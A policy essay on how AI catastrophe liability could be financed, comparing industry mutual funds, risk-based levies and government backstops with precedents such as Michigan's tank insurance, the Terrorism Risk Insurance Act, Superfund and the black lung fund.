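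By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan, which needed another $234 million, closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. One large insurer's yearly prices ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a station that had already had a leak paid 10 to 20 percent extra.

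*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used state records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks before and after the change. Illinois was the main comparison because its stations resembled Michigan's and its records were better than Indiana's.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
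| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites, or 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. That difference amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years and about $400 million saved in cleanup.

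About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations removed more of their tanks, especially old ones, than similar stations in Illinois. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier. The other half came from closures. The stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more than those that closed in Illinois, although the share that closed was no larger.

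The study is strong evidence that prices changed what owners did, but only one state changed its policy, so something else particular to Michigan could explain part of the result. Michigan also started with more old tanks, so it had more room to improve. Installation dates were missing for 14 percent of tanks in Michigan and 53 percent in Illinois, so the researchers had to estimate when some stations were open. They also could not rule out that privately insured owners left more leaks unreported. They thought this unlikely, because inspectors would probably find a hidden leak and the penalty was $11,000 a day. Nine more states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues recommended repeating the study in those states.

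The comparison with AI is weaker still. Before the change, Michigan's sites had more than 1,500 leaks a year, and the average cleanup cost $125,000. Insurers also knew that a tank's age, its material and whether it had a second wall affected the risk. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. Michigan's reform raised the price of cover and tied it to risk at the same time, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Developers already paying a large flat charge might respond less to a risk weight than station owners did when their nearly free cover ended.

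Fuel tank owners do resemble AI developers in that many could not pay for the harm they might cause. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can work in such cases when fines do not, because small companies can escape a fine by going bankrupt. Owners have to pay a premium before anything goes wrong, as developers would with an advance contribution but not with an after-loss assessment.

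### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Trout argues that insurers can make customers safer, but only under certain conditions. He expects them to make the most effort when:

- a few large customers buy very large policies, so that close inspection is worth the cost;
- the policy covers catastrophes, so that the insurer cannot simply wait for claims and learn from them;
- the insurer specialises in one industry and, ideally, belongs to its customers;
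- it has little competition, so that rivals cannot copy its safety research and undercut its prices; and
- the law imposes strict liability, which leaves less to gain from clever lawyers.

A frontier developers' mutual could meet all these conditions, and Trout designed his proposal with them in mind. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the article.

He lists the Michigan research among studies showing that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but most of those leaks were small and frequent. The mutual insurers are a better example, as they account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety. He also cites research by Jin and Vasserman on American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them about 30 percent safer still.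 But insurers get new data from every car journey, whereas a developer may go for decades without a catastrophe.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. According to Trout's account of their research, cyber insurers based prices mainly on facts that were easy to check, such as a customer's size and industry, rather than on how secure the customer was. After a breach, they sometimes hired lawyers who kept damaging technical findings private. This reduced what the insurer might have to pay but made it harder for anyone to learn from the failure.

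Trout replies that cyber insurers have had some influence, for example by refusing to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. He also shows that they have priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents for each dollar of premiums. This is good evidence that insurers' finances are sound, but not that they improve security. An insurer can profit from its customers as a group without knowing which of them are careful, and Trout accepts that we can learn little from the figures about its prices for individual customers.

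The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cyber insurers compete for many customers, usually sell small policies and often exclude catastrophes, so they fail most of Trout's conditions. Schwarcz and Wolff have good evidence that ordinary insurance would do little for AI safety, and Trout agrees that requiring broad, shallow cover would be nearly useless. CSIS adds that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", excluding AI risks instead of setting standards for customers to meet. It is still unclear whether a specialised mutual would do better, because the main precedents come from industries whose dangers are much better understood than those of AI.

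Trout's condition that one insurer cover every frontier developer could also backfire where victims must prove negligence. Courts often judge negligence by what a company's competitors normally do, so a safety improvement by C could make A, D and E look negligent and increase the insurer's losses. The insurer would then have a reason to help the weakest members catch up but not to encourage the best to go further. Strict liability would remove this problem, because members would owe damages whatever the industry's standards were.

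### A fund with five members and no claims

Insurers normally charge customers more after a claim, but a fund with five members could not learn much about each member's risk from past claims. Suppose A has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and D has a 0.4 percent chance. After ten years, A would have a 98 percent chance of a clean record and D a 96 percent chance, so their records would probably look the same even though D is twice as dangerous.

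Waiting longer to collect claims data might not help. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, models can handle tasks eight times as long as those of a year earlier could, so even a good record of past claims would cover products that no longer exist.

They suggest using test scores in place of some of the missing claims data. Insurers could test how reliably a system works, hire experts to attack it and give discounts for particular safeguards. They recommend a published rating schedule like the one American insurers use to grade towns' fire protection. A fund for five developers could afford much more thorough tests than a cyber insurer with thousands of customers. Members could also lend the fund engineers, as nuclear companies have done. But outsiders would need to decide the scores, because every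 member would gain from marking down its rivals.

California's S.B. 53, passed in 2025, already requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). A fund could compare these reports with its own tests. But if a bad result increased a developer's charge, the developer would have a reason to investigate less or to let its lawyers control the findings, as happened in cyber insurance. The fund could weaken that incentive by charging more for failing to report a problem than for having one.

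If Trout is right, having few members is an advantage, because the fund could know each of them well and insist on specific precautions. If the fund went the way of cyber insurance, it would end up charging by revenue while describing its charges as risk-based. A cautious fund could prepare for both outcomes by making a few well-understood safeguards a condition of membership, charging mainly by revenue, and keeping the risk weights close together until it had evidence that they predicted losses.

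If weights were limited to between 0.8 and 1.25, for example, C would owe $2.8 billion of the $12 billion and D would owe $1.7 billion. If the auditors had misjudged D and it was as safe as A, D would overpay by about $290 million. With weights between 0.5 and 2, it would overpay by about $1.2 billion, or 8 percent of its yearly revenue. But the narrower range would give D less reason to improve, so the fund would have to rely mostly on its membership conditions to make developers safer.

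## When would public money pay, and on what terms?

Developers can pay only a limited amount, however they divide the bill. In the layered arrangement described at the start, the industry's money ran out at $10 billion and the state paid the rest. A government could also contribute earlier, by helping to start the fund or lending to it, or later, if legislators voted for relief after a disaster.

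### Four forms of public money

The table follows American budget practice.

| Form | When it reaches the budget | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting grant | When the fund opens | Taxpayers, unless the law makes developers repay it |
| Loan to the fund | The expected loss counts when the government lends, and any further loss when the fund defaults | Developers, with taxpayers covering any default |
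| Guarantee above the industry's layer | Usually only when a disaster triggers it | Taxpayers, less any fees and recoupment |
| Appropriation voted after the disaster | When Congress votes the money | Taxpayers, with victims bearing whatever Congress leaves out |

A starting grant lets a fund cover its full layer sooner. The savings fund in the running example needs five yearly payments before it can cover its whole $9 billion layer. With a $7 billion grant, it would hold $9.3 billion after the first payment, but more than three-quarters of that would be taxpayers' money.

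A loan is most useful after a loss. When developer B failed, its four rivals owed $12 billion in five yearly instalments. If lenders charged 15 percent interest, the fund could borrow only $8.0 billion against those instalments. A government lending at 4 percent could advance $10.7 billion, so victims would receive much more of their money immediately. But if developer A failed before paying anything, the government would recover less than half the loan's value.

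A guarantee has an average yearly cost even if decades pass without a payment. It can easily look free because the federal budget generally records insurance commitments only as cash comes in or goes out. If a $100 billion disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a promise to pay everything above $10 billion would cost an average of $900 million a year.

If the government relies on an appropriation after a disaster, it makes no commitment beforehand, so victims cannot know whether they will receive anything. Congress can still act fast when it wants to. Within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it had voted $5 billion for the airlines and created a compensation fund for victims.

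### The backstop that CSIS proposes

CSIS recommends a government guarantee that would pay only after the industry's own money ran out, so that developers and their insurers kept a financial stake in preventing disasters. It wants Congress to prepare the guarantee now but introduce it in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first, because the government needs loss data to decide sensibly how much to promise. Federal and state officials would also identify which AI losses insurers no longer cover.

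In one passage CSIS calls for a backstop like the American terrorism insurance programme, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers the nuclear model. The federal government withdrew its indemnity for large reactors in 1982, although CSIS describes it as backing the nuclear industry's two layers. Congress would therefore have to design the public layer for AI largely from scratch.

CSIS writes that Trout and colleagues sketch an AI scheme with about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In their report, however, Trout and colleagues give $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers for nuclear power, and in a note to their diagram of an AI scheme they call the proportions illustrative. Neither sum is an estimate of what AI developers could afford or what victims would need.

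CSIS makes a stronger case when it asks Congress to define three things in advance: the event that triggers the guarantee, the size of loss required, and the official who certifies that both conditions are met. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which about $1.4 billion depended on whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

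Each definition would be hard to write for AI. CSIS suggests defining the event as a specified kind of failure in a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on. That would cover a defect that disrupted thousands of businesses, but it might not cover a terrorist's use of a model to design a pathogen, because the model could have worked as its developer intended. A definition based on the harm would cover both cases, but someone would have to decide how much the model had contributed.

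The loss threshold raises a similar problem. If 10,000 businesses each lost $1 million, their losses would count as $10 billion only if the law treated them as one event. It could group all losses caused by the same fault within, say, 30 days.

The Treasury Secretary certifies acts of terrorism. An AI scheme could use the same official, but a government that had promoted a company's models might hesitate to declare that one of them had caused a catastrophe. A deadline and a right of appeal would make the decision harder to avoid.

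### How the terrorism programme divides a loss

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002. Insurers and reinsurers had abandoned terrorism cover after the previous year's attacks (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). Many bank loans required borrowers to carry that cover, and Trout and colleagues write that its disappearance halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft. The Act makes insurers offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. In return, the government promises to reimburse part of a very large loss and charges insurers nothing in advance.

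The programme now works in six steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million in insured losses.
2. Federal payments become available only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the year. This is the programme's trigger.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before on the types of policy the Act covers.
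4. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.
5. Federal payments stop when the year's insured losses reach $100 billion. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing beyond that point either.
6. The Treasury recoups some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including those of customers who never bought terrorism cover.

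Suppose an attack causes $32 billion in insured losses, the same amount as developer B's disaster. The insurers involved earned $60 billion in eligible premiums the year before, so their deductibles total $12 billion. The government then pays:

($32 billion − $12 billion) × 80% = $16 billion

The insurers pay the other $16 billion. The Act also sets an amount that the insurance market as a whole should bear, equal to the recent average of all insurers' combined deductibles. It has exceeded $40 billion since 2020. Because that is more than the whole loss in this example, the Treasury must recover everything it paid plus another 40 percent:

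$16 billion × 140% = $22.4 billion

Taxpayers would eventually come out $6.4 billion ahead, ignoring interest. But they would do much worse after a larger attack. If insured losses reached $100 billion and the insurers involved had $150 billion in eligible premiums, their deductibles would total $30 billion. The government would pay $56 billion and insurers $44 billion. If the market's required share were $50 billion, the Treasury would have to recover only the $6 billion gap between that share and what insurers paid, plus 40 percent, for a total of $8.4 billion. Recovering the remaining $47.6 billion would be optional.

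Applying this formula directly to AI developers would weaken the pressure on the company that caused the loss. B's yearly revenue is $60 billion, so a 20 percent deductible would again be $12 billion. B would pay $16 billion in total, whereas under Friedman's scheme it would pay the full $20 billion it could afford before anyone else paid. The state would also be helping B while B's rivals still had money. If the Treasury then recouped $22.4 billion from the five developers, they would owe 11 percent of a year's revenue when that revenue might be falling.

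### How renewals moved the cost

Congress intended the programme to be temporary but renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The original Act had only the $5 million certification threshold. The 2005 renewal added a separate trigger of $50 million for 2006 and $100 million for 2007, and Congress later raised it to $200 million. The next table applies the rules of different years to the same $32 billion loss, again assuming $60 billion in premiums.

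| Rules in | Deductible | Federal share above it | Insurers pay | Government pays | Treasury must recoup | Left with taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% | 90% | $7.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 2005 | 15% | 90% | $11.3 billion | $20.7 billion | $3.7 billion | $17.0 billion |
| 2008 | 20% | 85% | $15.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $16.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
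| 2020 onwards | 20% | 80% | $16.0 billion | $16.0 billion | $22.4 billion | Gain of $6.4 billion |

Insurers' own payments more than doubled between the first row and the last. The surcharge grew far more, so much of the cost moved from taxpayers to businesses that buy insurance. Congress scheduled some of the changes in advance through the 2015 law, which raised the trigger by $20 million and lowered the federal share by one percentage point each year until 2020, without another vote.

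The Act is due to expire on 31 December 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it for seven years, and the Senate unanimously passed its own extension on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so after the Senate vote Congress still had to agree on a single version.

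The House bill would raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). This threshold is separate from the $200 million trigger. The bill would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun deciding whether to certify an attack, and let it say publicly when it was not considering certification. Similar rules in an AI scheme could spare victims a long wait to learn whether certification was being considered.

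An expiry date gives Congress regular chances to charge the industry more, but it also makes the cover less dependable. Congress let the terrorism insurance programme lapse for about two weeks at the start of 2015. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners of commercial buildings, says some borrowers fell into technical default and financing slowed. It was lobbying for renewal, so it had reason to stress the damage. It also warns that policies sold in 2027 could contain notices that terrorism cover will stop when the year ends. For AI, Congress could keep the guarantee in force for several years while raising the industry's share on a fixed schedule, as it did in 2015.

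The programme may have kept terrorism cover on sale, but no attack has yet met its conditions for payment. As a result, nobody has seen whether the government would certify an attack promptly, pay insurers on time and then impose a surcharge of billions of dollars on businesses.

### Would the government pay anyway?

Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster or let a critical industry collapse, so it already carries the risk of an AI catastrophe, even without a formal commitment. If it formally agreed to cover that risk, it could at least charge developers in advance. Trout and colleagues add that a company expecting a rescue has less reason to prepare, and that insurance should make it pay for the risk it currently leaves to taxpayers.

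Tran sets out the opposing case. Public money helped pay for vaccine injuries and contain financial crises because the alternative was immediate harm to all of society. Commercial companies drive most AI development, and its benefits are less clearly public. A state guarantee could leave taxpayers with the losses while developers kept the profits, and countries might compete to attract developers with looser rules. Tran finds much more academic support for paying victims without proof of fault than for having the state underwrite the whole cost. The main exceptions are cases where the government itself runs, sponsors or directly benefits from the risky activity.

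Tran also suggests that a slow government response to an AI incident might do less harm than delay in a pandemic or financial crisis. That is plausible for a faulty chatbot but much less so for an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid, which are among the disasters a backstop would exist to cover.

Whether a guarantee makes developers careless depends largely on how the government charges for it. Suppose a safeguard would cost B $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard would prevent $500 million in damage a year on average, so it is worth buying. The table shows how much B would save by adopting the safeguard, assuming that B can pay $20 billion on its own and that it pays only the first $1 billion under the layered scheme.

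| Arrangement | B's average yearly saving | Does the $300 million safeguard pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| No fund and no guarantee | $100 million | No |
| Layers with a free guarantee | $5 million | No |
| Layers with a guarantee fee based on revenue | $5 million | No |
| Layers with an accurate risk-based guarantee fee | $455 million | Yes |

Under the accurate fee, B would save $5 million on its own retention and $450 million on its fee for the state's $90 billion guarantee. The other developers would save $45 million through the industry layer, but that would not reduce B's costs. Pricing the guarantee accurately therefore corrects B's incentive to be careful, which was already too small and would be weaker still if the guarantee were free. A revenue-based fee would compensate taxpayers for taking the risk but would not make B more careful.

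Trout's case is persuasive if the government can estimate the risk at least roughly. The survey he proposes for this has little practical evidence behind it, and developers would lobby for low fees. The terrorism programme is a discouraging precedent, because Congress has charged nothing in advance for more than two decades. Britain shows that a government can charge in advance, since Pool Re pays the Treasury a yearly premium for its guarantee.

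Trout and colleagues call the American programme "a straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has generated moral hazard, citing a 2011 study by Michel-Kerjan and Raschky of the corporate terrorism insurance market. The government does subsidise insurers by charging them nothing for its promise to pay, but after a loss like the $32 billion one above, the recoupment rules would recover more than the government paid. The evidence of moral hazard is also limited because no attack has been certified, so researchers can study only how insurers behaved before a loss.

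That evidence also shouldn't be applied to AI unchanged, because moral hazard is a bigger worry for AI than for terrorism. An insurer protected against terrorism losses might cover too many buildings in one district, but neither the insurer nor its customers carry out the attack. An AI developer decides how thoroughly to test its models and when to release them, so a free guarantee would protect the company whose choices affect the chance of disaster.

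The expected-rescue argument is also stronger for victims than for companies. A government could pay injured people immediately, take over their legal claims and pursue B until it was insolvent, so B's shareholders could still lose everything. The case for saving B itself would then depend on whether its bankruptcy would interrupt hospitals or other essential services that needed its models.

### What the state could ask for in return

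If accurate fees prove impossible, a government could make specific precautions a condition of the guarantee. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, disclosure rules and contributions to programmes that address disruption from AI. They also suggest that the government share summary results from its classified tests of whether models could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. Insurers could use these results, which no private evaluator could produce, to set better prices.

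CSIS recommends independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against published safety standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS research, so the CSIS recommendation is not fully independent. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five of these organisations from July 2027. A public guarantee could require every frontier developer to pass such a check each year and to report serious incidents quickly. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

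Protecting developers from liability because they passed a check could undermine the guarantee. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a verified developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the check covered, unless there was clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct. If a victim lost in court because of that presumption, there would be no award for the developer, the industry fund or the state to pay. Charging verified developers lower fees instead would reward them without reducing what victims could claim.

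Penalties raise the same concern. If B hid a dangerous test result and its model then caused a disaster, cancelling the state's guarantee would punish people who had no control over B. It would be better to pay the victims and require B to repay the state before paying its shareholders. The state could also suspend a developer's right to train new frontier models as soon as the developer broke a condition, which might prevent a disaster.

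Trout would give the guarantee an expiry date or make developers take on more of the risk as they become able to. The terrorism programme shows that this can work over time, but it began in a large, established insurance market, which a fund with five members would not have.

### China's risk reserves

China has started using public policy to expand insurance for AI. On 2 March 2026, four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. According to CSIS, these call for a coordinated national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance in priority industries, which include AI, computer chips, quantum technology, biomanufacturing and nuclear fusion. The first pilots will be in the regions around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong and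 Shenzhen.

The reserves are meant to help companies adopt new technology. They could do this by absorbing some early losses while insurers gathered data, which would make insurers willing to sell cover sooner. CSIS does not report how large the reserves would be, who would pay into them or what would trigger a payment, so it is unclear whether they would work as a grant, a loan or a guarantee, or how much of a catastrophe they could cover.

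The insurance Chinese companies have sold so far covers much smaller losses. PICC, the country's largest property insurer, covers claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property, misused their likeness or damaged their reputation. Technology insurance premiums reportedly grew about 44 percent in 2025, compared with about 7 percent for the whole insurance industry, though CSIS advises caution with Chinese insurance statistics. The state controls PICC, so the public would bear part of a very large loss even if the reserves held only insurers' money.

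China's approach could produce useful claims data and get insurers used to AI. But a policy meant to speed up adoption also increases the number of businesses that depend on the same models. Unless the reserves grew with that exposure, China could cover more ordinary claims but face a larger shortfall after a catastrophe.

### A fund that many countries would share

A national guarantee may do little for victims abroad. Tran outlines how countries could share the cost of AI harm that crosses borders, but deliberately proposes no specific institution. A global system would likely include liability without proof of fault, a common compensation fund, a rule making one company answerable for each kind of harm, and money from several governments.

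Covax, the programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, offers a partial precedent. It worked with the World Health Organization and UNICEF to set up compensation schemes for people injured by those vaccines. Claimants did not have to prove that a manufacturer was at fault, and the schemes could operate in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could likewise give victims a single place to claim, although proving that a particular AI model caused a loss would often be harder than proving that someone had received a vaccine.

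For larger losses, Tran looks to the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents among mainly European countries. It requires at least €700 million from private insurance, then at least €500 million from the country where the accident happened, and then at least €300 million from the member states together. These minimums total €1.5 billion, which would cover 1.5 percent of a €100 billion AI loss. Governments would have to promise far more than they have for nuclear accidents before a global fund could make much difference to a catastrophe.

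They would also have to agree on who pays. Tran describes disputes over whether careful countries should pay for others' mismanagement, and whether a country with little or no nuclear industry should help cover larger and riskier foreign plants. The same disputes would arise over AI, as this hypothetical $10 billion fund illustrates.

| Member | Share of AI revenue | Share of economic output | Pays if AI revenue decides | Pays if economic output decides |
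|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 70% | 30% | $7.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Country Q | 25% | 20% | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| All others | 5% | 50% | $0.5 billion | $5.0 billion |

Charging countries by AI revenue seems fairer, because those that profit most would pay most. But it makes the fund depend on Country P, which could cut it to $3 billion by refusing to join. Charging by economic output spreads the cost more widely but makes countries with almost no AI industry pay half of it. High minimum payments could also exclude poor countries, whose citizens might need the fund most.

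P and Q would find it especially hard to cooperate if they were the United States and China. Tran warns that their rivalry may create mistrust and make agreements on liability or insurance hard to negotiate. Tran also warns that countries that put security and economic dominance first could leave harm abroad unaddressed. A shared emergency could temporarily change those incentives, as financial crises have done, but governments would then be negotiating after the damage.

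Countries willing to cooperate could start a fund without the others. Two nuclear liability treaties, the Paris Convention and the United Nations' Vienna Convention, operated independently until the late 1980s. Until then, an accident in a country in one treaty did not automatically create liability to victims in a country in the other. China has nuclear operators but belongs to neither. An AI fund that began the same way would leave similar gaps, and the largest could be in the countries where frontier developers are based.

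## What happens when a fund's levy lapses or its payers shrink?

A fund can run low on money without a catastrophe if legislators let its levy expire or the industry that pays it declines. Both have happened to American funds for toxic waste sites, oil spills and miners' lung disease. Unless otherwise noted, the tables below use American fiscal years, which end on 30 September of the year named.

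### Superfund: taxes that vanished for 26 years

Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up land contaminated with hazardous waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes polluters pay if it can find them and they have the money, and a trust fund helps pay for the remaining sites. Taxes on petroleum, chemicals and corporate income provided most of the fund's revenue until they expired at the end of 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*.

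The fund had savings, so the effect was gradual. In 1998, GAO projected that about $1.78 billion would remain at the end of that year. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that EPA had spent the last of the tax receipts by the end of fiscal 2003. After that, general taxpayers paid most of the cost.

| Fiscal year | Industry taxes | General revenue | Settlements with polluters, including interest |
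|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1995 | Most of the fund's income | A supplement | No comparable figure |
| 2004 | None | $1.24 billion (in 2003 dollars) | No comparable figure |
| 2025 | $1.46 billion | $538 million | $525 million |
| 2026 | $1.61 billion | $283 million | $545 million (estimate) |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1.71 billion | $290 million | $555 million |

The general revenue figures from 2025 onwards are annual appropriations, which may include small sums from other sources. The 2025 figure is from ECOS (2026), an association of state environmental agencies, and most of the other recent figures are from EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026).

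Congress revived the chemical taxes in a 2021 law, at double their 1995 rates, but only until the end of 2031. A 2022 law revived the petroleum tax with no expiry date and raised it from 9.7 to 16.4 cents a barrel. The corporate tax never returned because Congress had repealed it in 2014.

The revived taxes have partly replaced public money. In fiscal 2026 they provided about $150 million more than the year before, but the annual appropriation fell by $255 million. Leaving settlements aside, the programme had about $100 million less in new money. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, defends this approach by saying that Congress imposed the taxes to finance most of the programme.

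The effect of the taxes on the pace of cleanup is harder to determine. Superfund's appropriations fell by a third in real terms between fiscal 1993 and 2004, according to GAO's *Superfund Program*. That probably slowed work at sites where no polluter could pay, but the loss of the taxes did not force Congress to cut the budget, since GAO had found no legal obstacle to financing the whole programme from general revenue.

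After the taxes returned, EPA started new cleanup projects at 22 sites in fiscal 2023 and planned to start work at 25 more in 2024 (EPA, 2025). It was also spending appropriations and supplemental money, so these counts do not show what the taxes achieved. A convincing study would compare sites that depend on the fund with sites where polluters pay, before and after each change in the taxes. It would also have to allow for some sites being much harder to clean up than others.

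### The oil spill fund: a growing balance and an expired tax

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the government's response to oil spills and compensates people for some of the damage. Congress created it in 1986, but the tax that finances it began only in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The government can recover the fund's costs from whoever caused the spill.

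The tax has expired four times. The table combines the history in the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) with later announcements. Years are calendar years except where marked.

| Years | Tax per barrel | Other income |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | 5 cents | Money transferred from older liability funds |
| 1995–2005 | None | Interest, penalties and costs recovered from polluters |
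| 2006–18 | 5 cents, rising to 8 and then 9, with a short lapse at the start of 2018 | The same |
| 2019 | None | The same |
| 2020–25 | 9 cents | The same, including $362 million of interest in fiscal 2024 |
| 2026 | None | The same, including $76 million a year in Deepwater Horizon penalties until 2031 |

The tax raised about $500 million a year on average, according to Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018). The IRS has confirmed that the tax expired again on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser reported in June 2026 that it was still not in force.

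The fund's balance nevertheless rose from $485 million in fiscal 2006 to $9.6 billion in fiscal 2024, and its interest alone has recently exceeded what Congress spends from it. In ordinary years the fund could keep growing without the tax, which makes the case for renewing the tax easy to dismiss.

That case depends on how large a spill the fund should be able to cover. BP and other companies paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars, for the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. If the companies responsible for a similar spill could not pay, the fund's balance would equal about 14 percent of the cost, but the fund could spend no more than $1.5 billion on a single spill, or about 2 percent. Extending the tax would not help victims of such a spill unless Congress also raised the limit.

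The fund also covers risks whose owners do not pay into it. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the tax does not apply to crude oil from oil sands, even though the fund can pay to clean it up. Bills to close this gap were still before Congress in 2025. PEER, an environmental group, says the fund also covers cargo ships, whose owners do not contribute.

### The black lung fund: a shrinking industry with old debts

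Black lung is an incurable disease caused by breathing coal dust. A miner's employer must pay disability and medical benefits, but if no responsible company can pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund does. Congress set up the fund in 1977 so that the coal industry would pay instead of taxpayers.

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund started with liabilities it had collected no money to cover. It had to pay miners who had left the industry before 1970 and reimburse the Treasury for some earlier benefits. The tax, initially 50 cents per ton of underground coal and 25 cents per ton of surface coal, did not raise enough to cover the fund's costs. Congress doubled the rates from 1982 and raised them by another 10 percent in 1986, according to *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* (Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo, 2023). It also suspended interest on the fund's debt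 to the Treasury for five years, but the debt kept growing once interest resumed.

In 2008 Congress forgave $6.4 billion of the fund's debt and refinanced another $6.5 billion, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Szymendera and colleagues, who count the debt differently, report that it fell from $10.4 billion to $6.2 billion. Officials expected the fund to repay the rest by 2040, but coal production declined and the tax raised less than they had forecast.

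| Fiscal year | Coal tax | Other income | Borrowing from the Treasury | Debt at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $286 million | $25 million | $2.2 billion before repayments | $4.6 billion |
| 2025 | $243 million | $3 million | $243 million after repayments | $5.2 billion |
| 2026 (estimate) | $209 million | $2 million | $274 million after repayments | $5.5 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $179 million | $2 million | $314 million after repayments | $5.8 billion |

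The Office of Management and Budget (2026) reports that the fund's income exceeded its benefits and running costs by about $64 million in fiscal 2025, but the fund also owed $261 million in interest. The office expects income to fall about $19 million short of benefits and running costs by 2027, even before interest.

Bankruptcies have also added to the fund's costs, because it takes over benefit payments when mining companies that insure themselves go bankrupt. In 2017, coal bankruptcies moved more than 2,500 claims to the fund, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2018), which campaigns for miners with the disease. The center also reports GAO's finding at the time that a 25 percent increase in the tax would let the fund pay off its debt by 2050.

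Congress instead let the higher tax rates expire at the end of 2018, which cut the tax by more than half. The higher rates returned in 2020 and expired again for the first nine months of 2022. Congress then restored them permanently, and the fund's revenue rose from $180 million in fiscal 2022 to $295 million in 2023, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026). The debt has kept growing despite the higher rates because the industry is selling less taxable coal.

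Borrowing has kept miners' benefits paid. But because of the 2008 write-off, taxpayers bore billions of dollars in costs that Congress had meant the coal industry to pay, and may have to bear more.

### How an AI levy could erode

Suppose the five AI developers in the running example together pay $2 billion a year for five years. Their fund then holds $10.8 billion, enough for the industry's whole $9 billion layer. If the levy lapses for the next five years and nobody claims, interest at 4 percent raises the balance to $13.2 billion, compared with $24.0 billion if the levy had continued. If the worst plausible loss doubled every year over that period, the fund would cover a much smaller share of it than before. Legislators might still conclude that the fund is healthy because its balance grew, as they might with the oil spill fund.

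An expiry date helps companies that want to stop paying, because they only need to prevent a vote on renewal. In 2018 the coal industry lobbied against keeping the higher tax rates, according to Reuters reporting carried by Good Morning America. The 2008 law had already scheduled the cut, so the rates would fall unless Congress acted. The lobbying may not have caused the cut, since Congress often misses deadlines, and it restored the rates a year later.

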